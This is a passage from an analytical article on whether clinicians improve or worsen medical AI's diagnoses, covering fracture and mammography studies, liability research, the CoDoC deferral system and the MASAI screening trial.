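| Specificity, counting fractures | 96.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Sensitivity, counting patients | 93.2% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 95.6% |

In February, the radiologists missed 57 of 567 fractures, even though the software had marked all 57. They found all 37 fractures that the software missed, and they raised fewer false alarms, 19 compared with the software's 31.

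The software's lead matters less than the top row of the table suggests. It barely exceeds what chance could produce, and it nearly disappears when each patient counts only once. Many of the extra fractures the software found were presumably second or third breaks in patients whose radiologist had already found one. Missing those is usually less serious than sending someone home with no fracture diagnosed.

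Nobody recorded when radiologists opened the AI's output, so some of the 57 misses may have come from not looking rather than from disagreeing. The two months are also hard to compare because the software's sensitivity rose by almost 6 percentage points. Gurabi and colleagues suggest that it became more effective once it was part of the clinical workflow, but letting radiologists see its output can't change what it detects in an image. It seems more likely that the February fractures were easier to detect, or that the specialist judged them differently.

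### The argument for leaving the clinician out

If clinicians reject this much good advice, a sufficiently accurate AI might do better without them. In the JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that this is likely for five cognitive tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for use in some clinical workflows by 2030.

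Much of their evidence compares AI with doctors who don't have it. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of 302. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's conversational system AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 percent of cases and primary care physicians in 37 percent, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). A 2023 trial tested AI with real patients who had type 2 diabetes and needed to adjust their insulin. Patients guided by a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The result is impressive, but the task was narrow, and part of the advantage may come from how often software can check on a patient rather than from better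 judgement.

None of these comparisons shows that a doctor makes the AI worse, but Emanuel and colleagues cite a study that does. In it, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92 percent, compared with 76 percent for physicians using it. The gap seems to depend on how the two work together. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the system was set up for collaboration, doctors with AI and the AI alone did not differ reliably.

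A 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two improved on people alone, but where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. These findings don't show that AI makes doctors worse, because a doctor working with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than the doctor alone. For a hospital not yet ready to let software decide, the comparison with the doctor alone is the one that matters.

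Simple arithmetic explains why supervision becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a clinician corrects, and *r* the share of the AI's right answers that the clinician replaces with wrong ones. The clinician reduces the number of errors only if:

*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*)

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5 percent of 1,000 cases and the clinician corrects half of those 50 errors. The clinician then reduces total errors only by wrongly overruling fewer than 25 of the 950 correct answers, or about 2.6 percent. If the AI's error rate falls to 1 percent, the clinician corrects only 5 errors and must wrongly overrule fewer than 5 of 990 correct answers. That limit is about 0.5 percent, and few people could stay below it.

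However, the formula counts every error as equally bad. A clinician who overrules ten harmless recommendations to stop one lethal prescription increases the error count but is still well worth having. Most of the studies behind the essay report accuracy, which can't show whether clinicians make more minor errors in order to prevent serious ones.

Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. The Budapest results are consistent with this, at least when each patient is counted once.

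Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check how they chose their evidence, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. This is a fair objection, since models have improved a great deal. But their own comparison of 92 with 76 percent also comes from GPT-4, and newer models could plausibly change how well AI works with doctors as well as how well it works alone.

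### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A study that Microsoft published in Science on 22 October 2026 uses newer models. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

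The emergency cases are probably the better guide to ordinary practice, because most generalists rarely see diagnostic puzzles like the journal's cases. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says such cases normally go to specialists or teams, whom the study left out. It also says that much of the system's improvement came from the underlying models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it.

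The physicians' score depends heavily on what the researchers let them use. In a 2025 version of the test, 21 doctors scored 19.9 percent, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports, but they could not use the textbooks, search engines or colleagues they would have in a hospital. Doctors who were allowed to consult references still scored far below the system, so the restrictions do not explain the whole gap.

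EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. The figures also compare the system with doctors working without it, so they don't show whether a doctor reviewing its conclusions would raise or lower its accuracy.

### What a simulated case leaves out

Prasad, who criticised the JAMA essay in a blog post, argues that the cases in such studies are complete, consistent and true because a human expert has already assembled and checked them. A real patient may forget a symptom, misremember a drug or not mention an important detail until last. He points out that AMIE, which had outperformed doctors in simulated conversations, scored 56 percent on a hundred real patients, with a physician supervising each conversation. It is hard to say whether 56 percent is poor without a score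 for doctors on the same patients.

AI has also done well on unedited clinical material. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that included real emergency department cases. In one, an OpenAI reasoning model used the patient's records to flag possible heart inflammation from lupus, an autoimmune disease, which proved correct. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses another study, which looked at common acute complaints. In 111 cases, the AI and the physician disagreed and at least one of them gave inadequate or potentially harmful advice. The physician's advice was worse in 71 of these cases and the AI's in 40.

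These results are strong evidence that AI's advantage is not limited to simulations. But nurses and doctors write emergency records after questioning and examining the patient. An AI that reads these records well can reason from clinicians' observations, but it may still need clinicians to make them.

Some errors are visible only to someone with the patient. Gurabi and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman whose injured wrist still hurt in one spot the next day. Both the radiologist and the AI missed a small fracture that was faintly visible on the side view. Neither could feel the wrist, but a clinician who pressed on the painful spot would have had a reason to ask for a second look, however confident the two readings were.

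However, a clinician who is present can't always catch the error. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an example from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A physician may have no way to verify the information the AI used.

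In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji questions whether accuracy on cases can show that AI alone gives better care, though he doesn't object to the cases themselves. Hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by measuring processes, such as whether doctors follow guidelines, and have repeatedly found that better scores did not mean healthier patients. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which notes improved but treatment failure did not. The objection is a good one, but it applies equally to claims that a doctor supervising AI gives better care, if those claims also rest on accuracy on cases.

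Parsons and Rodman base their reply on accountability, and it would stand even if AI became more accurate than any doctor. Their October 2026 commentary, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), accepts that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. Deciding what to do next is different, they argue, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, and someone must answer for it. (Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.)

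This is a strong argument for keeping a clinician in charge of treatment decisions that depend on what the patient wants. It is weaker for deciding whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, because that question has a right answer. Parsons and Rodman also claim that a clinician who will be held responsible for the result weighs options differently from a system that won't be. That is plausible, but whether it improves decisions has to be tested, and fear of blame can make them worse.

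### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only if they are good at the task without it, and regular use of AI may weaken that skill. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

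The comparison was observational, so patients or workloads may also have changed. If endoscopists did lose skill, this would affect patients mostly when the AI was switched off or failed to mark a growth. In the formula above, losing skill lowers *c*, the share of AI errors that the clinician corrects, and probably raises *r*, the share of right answers that the clinician changes to wrong ones.

Emanuel and colleagues treat this loss of skill as a reason to expect AI to increasingly outperform doctors. The same evidence could instead support having clinicians work regularly without AI, so that they stay able to check it. The choice depends largely on how well the AI performs alone. For colonoscopy there isn't really a choice, since a person still has to do the examination.

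Clinicians can also learn from AI. During the 2025 study of AI Consult, the share of visits in which the officer's first notes triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that officers were improving their own practice. That may be true, but officers could also have learned what to type to avoid a red alert. Testing them without the tool would distinguish between these explanations.

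AI Consult comments on work the officer has already done, while a colonoscopy system can mark a polyp before the endoscopist sees it. People may learn more from corrections than from answers given in advance, but these two studies are far too different to establish that.

### Blame for overruling the AI

Some radiologists in the aneurysm study feared legal trouble if they ignored a mark, and research with mock jurors suggests they had reason to.

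In a 2025 study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, more than 1,300 members of the public judged invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The researchers varied what they told participants about the AI. In a second study, published in March 2026 and described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researchers gave 282 people the same case but varied how often the radiologist had read the scan.

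| The radiologist misses a brain bleed, and ... | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| there is no AI (2025) | 56.3% |
| the AI finds nothing either (2025) | 50% |
| the AI finds nothing either, and participants learn how often its negative results are wrong (2025) | about 33% |
| the AI flags the bleed (2025) | 72.9% |
| the AI flags the bleed, and the radiologist reads the scan once, afterwards (2026) | 74.7% |
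| the AI flags the bleed, and the radiologist reads the scan both before and afterwards (2026) | 52.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar result from the 2025 study for a missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7 percent of participants sided with the patient. Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

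The radiologist made the same mistake in each of these cases, so the differences come entirely from what the AI did and what participants knew about it. A participant could reasonably hold that ignoring a correct warning is worse than missing something unaided. But courts see a skewed sample of overruled warnings, because a radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm gives nobody a reason to sue. A radiologist who orders an unnecessary scan because of a false alarm rarely does enough harm to be sued. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits are therefore safest following up every flag.

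This pressure should make clinicians reject correct AI flags less often, but also accept more false alarms. Michael Bernstein, who led both studies, expects more of this "defensive medicine". It would also undo part of what the Budapest radiologists contributed, since they raised fewer false alarms than the software did.

In the 2026 study, most of the penalty disappeared when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's output. The result was 52.9 percent, close to the 56.3 percent that AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* cites for cases without AI. But a second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy AI to save time. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. The studies asked individuals for a verdict on a short written case, whereas real jurors deliberate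 after hearing experts from both sides.

In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to shield physicians when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible if they require doctors to use a particular product. An issue brief the AMA published the same month gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

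The AMA has an obvious interest in this, but the problem it describes is real. Bettelheim cites an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If such clauses hold up elsewhere, developers can avoid liability by requiring a human check, whether or not it protects patients. Shielding doctors from liability is also risky, because doctors who can't be blamed for following the AI have less reason to question it.

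### Dividing responsibility between doctor and AI

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether how responsibility is divided changes doctors' use of AI advice. Ninety-six physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam. For each case, they gave their own diagnosis, then saw one from GPT-5.2 with its reasons, and could change their answer if the two differed. The researchers told one group that the physician bore full responsibility and another that physician and AI shared it equally. A third group had a "dynamic" arrangement, in which reminders of responsibility appeared when physician and AI disagreed. A control group received no instructions about responsibility.

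| Group | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy, perhaps because they already assumed it. This is some evidence against the idea that accountability alone makes doctors more accurate. The lower score under shared responsibility could be due to chance.

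Physicians in the shared-responsibility and reminder groups changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, but the shared-responsibility group ended up with the lowest accuracy and the reminder group with the highest. If that pattern is real, the reminder helped physicians choose when to follow the AI, rather than just making them more willing to follow it. GPT-5.2 probably answered most of these exam questions correctly. If so, physicians in every group still rejected a lot of correct advice.

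There were only 24 physicians in each group, and they knew what they had been told about responsibility. A reminder that works over ten cases may lose its effect over thousands, as alerts tend to do, a possibility Liu and Wu raise. It is also unclear whether responsibility had much to do with the result, because the reminder prompted physicians to reconsider when one of the two opinions had to be wrong. A further trial could compare the reminder with a neutral message that only points out the disagreement and asks the physician to look again.

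## Choosing which cases a clinician reads

Most of the safeguards described so far require a clinician to look at every case, even though nearly all screening cases are normal. A hospital can instead use deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician. In triage, a clinician still reads every case, but the AI score determines how soon it is read or how many clinicians read it. Both methods save time but rely on the AI to identify which cases need a clinician's attention.

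### When handing a case over is worth it

Take all the people who get a particular AI score, and let *p* be the share of them who have the disease. A miss costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F* and the clinician's time costs *T*, all in the same units. Within this group, the clinician would miss a share *m* of the people with the disease and flag a share *f* of those without it. The expected cost per case is then:

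- if the AI clears the case: *p* × *M*
- if the AI flags it: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- if the clinician reads it: *p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* + *T*

The rule chooses the option with the lowest penalty at each score. In the invented example below, the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.1 for a reading.

| AI score | Share with cancer | Clinician misses | Clinician's false alarms | Cost if AI clears | Cost if AI flags | Cost if clinician reads |
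|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02% | 50% | 1% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 1% | 20% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| High | 60% | 5% | 30% | 60.00 | 0.40 | 3.22 |

The AI should clear cases with low scores, flag those with high scores and leave those in between to a clinician. If the clinician also read the high-scoring cases, they would wrongly dismiss one cancer in 20.

The values of *m* and *f* must be those for cases with that score, which can differ a lot from the clinician's average, because tumours that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for radiologists too. If the clinician missed 90 percent of the cancers in the middle band, the expected loss from a reading would be 1.05, and deferring would be slightly worse than flagging everyone. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI reading brain scans, traces deferral to Chow's "reject option", which formalised the trade-off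 between making errors and declining to answer. That trade-off covers only the machine's errors, and a hospital also has to know what happens to the cases the machine declines.

### When the model is confidently wrong

A deferral rule based on the AI's own confidence can catch only the errors the AI makes with low confidence. If a tumour looks like healthy tissue, the AI gives the scan a low score. The rule then clears the scan without a clinician seeing it, because clearing is the right choice on average for scans with low scores.

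Part of the problem is that the AI's score is a poor measure of confidence. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study led by Sarah Verboom, who explains that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Her team had the AI also estimate how uncertain its score was for each mammogram. The AI decided alone when this uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38 percent of examinations, and the rates of cancer detection and recall stayed about the same as when two radiologists read every examination.

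In two of the researchers' examples, the AI would have cleared a woman with invasive cancer, but its uncertainty was high, so radiologists would have read the scan. In a third, a 52-year-old woman had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The AI gave her scan a low score with low uncertainty and would have cleared her. The first radiologist also cleared her, and only the second flagged the scan. This was the only cancer found at screening that the AI would have missed under the rule, but a better measure of uncertainty cannot prevent this kind of miss.

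An AI's scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies. For example, of all the people to whom it gives a 1 percent chance of cancer, 1 percent have it. The cost comparison needs calibrated scores because it uses *p*. But calibration is a property of groups. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 10,000 women a 0.02 percent chance of cancer, two of them have cancer, and the score doesn't show which two.

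A model can also be well calibrated in one place and badly calibrated in another. *Answer or Defer?* notes that decisions based on such probabilities shift when the mix of cases does. If cancer were ten times as common among patients at the hospital in the example, about 0.2 percent of the low-scoring patients would have it. The expected loss would then be 0.20 for clearing them and 0.21 for reading them, so leaving out the clinician would have almost no advantage. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, cites evidence that deferral can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when the overall calibration error looks small.

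Another safeguard is to check whether a scan resembles those in the AI's training data and, if it doesn't, send it to a clinician whatever the AI's score. This can catch an image from a faulty scanner or a patient with an unusual implant. It won't catch a tumour that the AI fails to recognise on an ordinary-looking scan. It may also miss a change that affects every scan but is too small to make any one of them look unusual. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in England's National Health Service, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough to require new thresholds.

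### How CoDoC finds the band

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), the best-known deferral system in medicine, uses past cases to learn when the clinician is a more reliable reader than the AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) described the system. Most of the team worked at Google, and Nature Medicine published the final version in 2023. CoDoC is an add-on that doesn't change the image-reading AI or process images itself, so a hospital could in principle use it with a product whose inner workings are secret.

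CoDoC starts from a tuning set of past cases that records the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It sorts these cases into four groups, based on whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician flagged or cleared them, and estimates how the AI's scores are spread within each group.

The hospital then fixes the AI's threshold and picks a weight λ between 0 and 1 that sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. CoDoC looks for the rule that maximises λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity. At each score, it works out how much this total would change if the clinician decided instead of the AI. Above the threshold, where the AI flags everyone, a clinician can change the result only by clearing people:

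advantage of the clinician = (1 − λ) × (share of healthy people with this score whom the clinician clears) − λ × (share of sick people with this score whom the clinician clears)

One share is of all healthy people and the other is of all sick people, whatever their score. The first term measures false alarms avoided, and the second measures cancers missed. Below the threshold, the clinician's advantage comes from flagging sick people whom the AI would have cleared, minus the false alarms this brings. CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever the advantage is positive, typically in a band of middling scores, and the AI decides the cases on either side.

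Most tuning sets contain few cancers, which makes it hard to choose thresholds reliably. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes an earlier system that also used two thresholds to separate confident from unconfident cases. Dvijotham and colleagues argue that when cancers are few, many pairs of thresholds do equally well on the tuning set, but some of them do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the four distributions, so that each past case also counts a little towards neighbouring scores. The two approaches gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets, but smoothing helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

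### What CoDoC achieved on past cases

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In standard practice there, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle the result. Dvijotham and colleagues report that when CoDoC handed its uncertain cases to this same process, there were 25 percent fewer false alarms than in standard practice, at the same miss rate. Human readings fell by 66 percent, from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. At the setting shown in the preprint's results table, false alarms fell by less, about a fifth, from 3.9 to 3.1 percent of healthy women, and sensitivity was slightly higher. In this simulation, the combination was more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

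The tuberculosis results are more informative about when deferral works, because they show that a reader who is worse than the AI on average can still be better within a certain range of AI scores. The team applied CoDoC to chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, using five commercial AI products to decide who needed a laboratory test. All five outperformed the radiologists overall, but deferring some cases to a radiologist cut false alarms by 5 to 15 percent for three of the products without reducing sensitivity.

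Deferral did not improve the two strongest products. To test whether a better rule would help, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate bands and tuned it on the same cases used to test it. It still gained almost nothing. If radiologists aren't more reliable than the AI at any score, no rule based on that score can improve on the AI. A hospital could check this on its own past cases before paying anyone to review an AI's doubtful ones.

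All of this was simulation, and *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the research "purely theoretical" and based on historic data. The clinicians whose opinions CoDoC used had read every case in the ordinary way. Under a real deferral rule, they would see only the cases that the AI found difficult, and would know that it had found them difficult. This may matter a good deal, since *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. If the same happens under a deferral rule, *m* will rise as soon as the rule comes into use, and a band tuned on old readings will be wrong.

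### Later deferral systems

Later research has not shown that more elaborate rules do better. Many of these rules use the image as well as the score to learn which cases to defer. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested two such methods on a set of eye images. These methods learned shortcuts, such as tending to defer cases with a particular diagnosis, and generally did worse than methods that simply estimated the AI's uncertainty.

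In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested learned deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help, whereas such research usually simulates the human readers. A rule that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist for each X-ray was right 92.0 percent of the time, the same as the AI alone. When the rule could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy reached 97.5 percent, compared with 92.3 percent when AI-assisted radiologists read every case.

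That is a large gain, but the rule did equally well when its only input was the name of the condition. That version can't distinguish one patient from another, so it amounts to a list of which conditions to leave to the AI, which to a radiologist and which to both. Such a list would be easy to use and audit. But it would not judge case by case, as deferral is meant to, so it would not help a patient whose pneumonia was unusually hard to see. The researchers also pooled the radiologists into a single average reader, and overall accuracy does not show whether the gain came from fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

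No prospective trial of CoDoC seems to have followed. The strongest prospective evidence comes from a much simpler rule.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested triage in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a commercial product called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, the second knowing the first one's opinion. In the 0.8 percent of cases where the software produced no score, the mammogram went through standard double reading.

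Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists saw these marks only after first looking at the images without them. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In either group, they could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, Lancet, 2026) reported the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, after two years of follow-up. The figures on recalls and readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same women.

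| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The MASAI trial tested whether AI support was non-inferior to double reading, meaning that it would produce at most 20 percent more interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI support to the rate with double reading was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its goal. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with no clear harm to the women.

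News reports often went further. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also reported a 12 percent reduction due to AI. The 12 percent is the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The same caution applies to the lower numbers of large and aggressive interval cancers in the AI group, which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively.

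The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031), but it mostly reflects more cancers found at screening rather than fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Chance aside, most of the extra cancers were presumably ones that a later screening would have found or that would never have caused trouble.

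Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and 23 were in situ. Finding a cancer one screening round earlier may well help the woman, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms only harms her. Lång and colleagues expected later screening rounds to help show how much of the increase is early detection, because a cancer found early can't be counted as new in a later round.

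MASAI also can't show which part of the procedure produced the benefit, because readers in the AI group had both the AI's scores and marks and a different workload. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to make readers less likely to recall low-risk women and more likely to recall high-risk ones. This deliberately relies on automation bias, and the equal specificity in the two groups suggests that it did no harm on average. Radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it, but the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether they did better than the AI would have alone. The trial took place at one reading centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists.

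### Clearing scans that nobody reads

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every mammogram. An analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group shows why many people want to drop some of those readings.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | about 5,080 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 14 |

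Three-quarters of the women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers in their mammograms. Lång and colleagues do not report how many they missed. The radiologists knew the scores were low, which may have made them look less closely, and the analysis came too early to count interval cancers.

A much larger study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), covers both kinds of cancer. The researchers ran Vara, a commercial product, on just over a million Norwegian mammograms taken over 18 years. Two radiologists had read each mammogram without AI, finding 5,977 cancers. Another 1,812 appeared as interval cancers. The researchers calculated how many of these the AI would have cleared at several cut-offs. The table below scales their counts to a programme that screens 100,000 women.

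| Share of scans the AI clears unread | Cancers lost that radiologists had found | Interval cancers also cleared | Additional scans cleared for each additional cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 34 | 24,200 |
| 70% | 11 | 61 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 20 | 82 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 42 | 110 | 460 |

At the 70 percent cut-off, the programme would save 140,000 readings, and radiologists would not see 72 of the cancers. Both the AI and the radiologists had missed 61 of these, though some may have been invisible on the mammogram or not yet present. The programme would therefore lose 11 of the 588 cancers that radiologists would have found, lowering sensitivity by about 1.4 percentage points.

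The last column matters most for choosing a cut-off. Moving from 80 to 90 percent misses one more cancer for every 460 additional scans cleared. The average at 90 percent is one missed cancer for every 2,200 scans cleared, but that includes tens of thousands of very safe scans. With the invented costs used earlier, reading those 460 scans twice would cost 92 and the missed cancer 100, so the step is close to break-even even before counting the false alarms that readers would add. A programme that considers a miss more serious than that should clear fewer scans.

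At the 70 percent cut-off, the AI would have cleared 107 cancers in the full Norwegian dataset. Both radiologists had rated 12 of these as at least moderately suspicious, so the AI's confident errors included cancers that people could see. The 107 were not all harmless, since about 85 percent were invasive, with a typical diameter of 10 millimetres.

Hovda and colleagues set their cut-offs after the fact, so that exactly 70 percent of their own scans fell below them. A working programme has to fix a cut-off in advance, and the share of scans below it can then differ from the share intended. Transpara's makers calibrated its scale to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but in MASAI only 7 percent of women scored 10 and 77 percent scored 1 to 7. There is also no agreed way to choose the cut-off, so *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein,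 Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for weighing the reduction in caseload against the risks.

In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI tagged 154,891 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group as normal, and radiologists read them anyway. They recalled 1,905 of the women examined, 20 of whom had cancer. Clearing these scans unread would therefore have missed 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women a false alarm. Avoiding false alarms is a better argument for clearance than saving time, since the women themselves benefit.

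The figure of 20 may be too low, however. In the control group, where the AI ran in the background, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the AI classified as normal, or about one in 4,300, compared with one in 7,700 in the AI group. The difference may mean little, because the study was not randomised and the radiologists' reading behaviour affected which scans ended up in which group. But it would be expected if a "normal" tag made radiologists look less carefully. In that case, a hospital that judged the safety of clearance by how few cancers its readers found among tagged scans would underestimate how many cancers clearance would miss.

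The same software also prompted radiologists to look again at some scans it rated highly suspicious, and they diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting such a prompt. A second radiologist might have flagged some of these anyway. But if most would otherwise have been missed, a programme could clear normal-looking scans without a radiologist reading them and still find more cancers overall than before.

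However, the gains and losses would fall on different women. If the AI clears a woman who has cancer, she gets a normal result, and nobody learns of the mistake until she has symptoms or returns for her next screening, unless the programme re-reads a sample of cleared scans. Verboom expects that some women will eventually go home without a radiologist having looked at their mammogram, but told RSNA that "we're not there yet" and that most women want at least one radiologist to read theirs.

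## Second readers and arbitration

Most breast screening programmes outside the United States use double reading, in which two people read every mammogram and each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If both clear her, she gets a normal result. If they disagree, another reader or a small panel makes the final decision, a step called arbitration. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) makes double reading mandatory in its guidance *Breast screening*. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged for recall. At four of the five NHS services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the two readings were not fully independent.

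Arbitration mainly removes false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging describes a British study of 805,206 women in which the first reader flagged 4.76 percent and at least one of the two readers flagged 6.19 percent. After arbitration, the centres recalled 4.08 percent, fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled.

An arbitrator can dismiss a correct flag as well as a false one, and never sees a woman whom both readers cleared. For any group of cancers, then:

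share recalled = (share that at least one reader flags) × (share of those flagged that are still recalled after arbitration)

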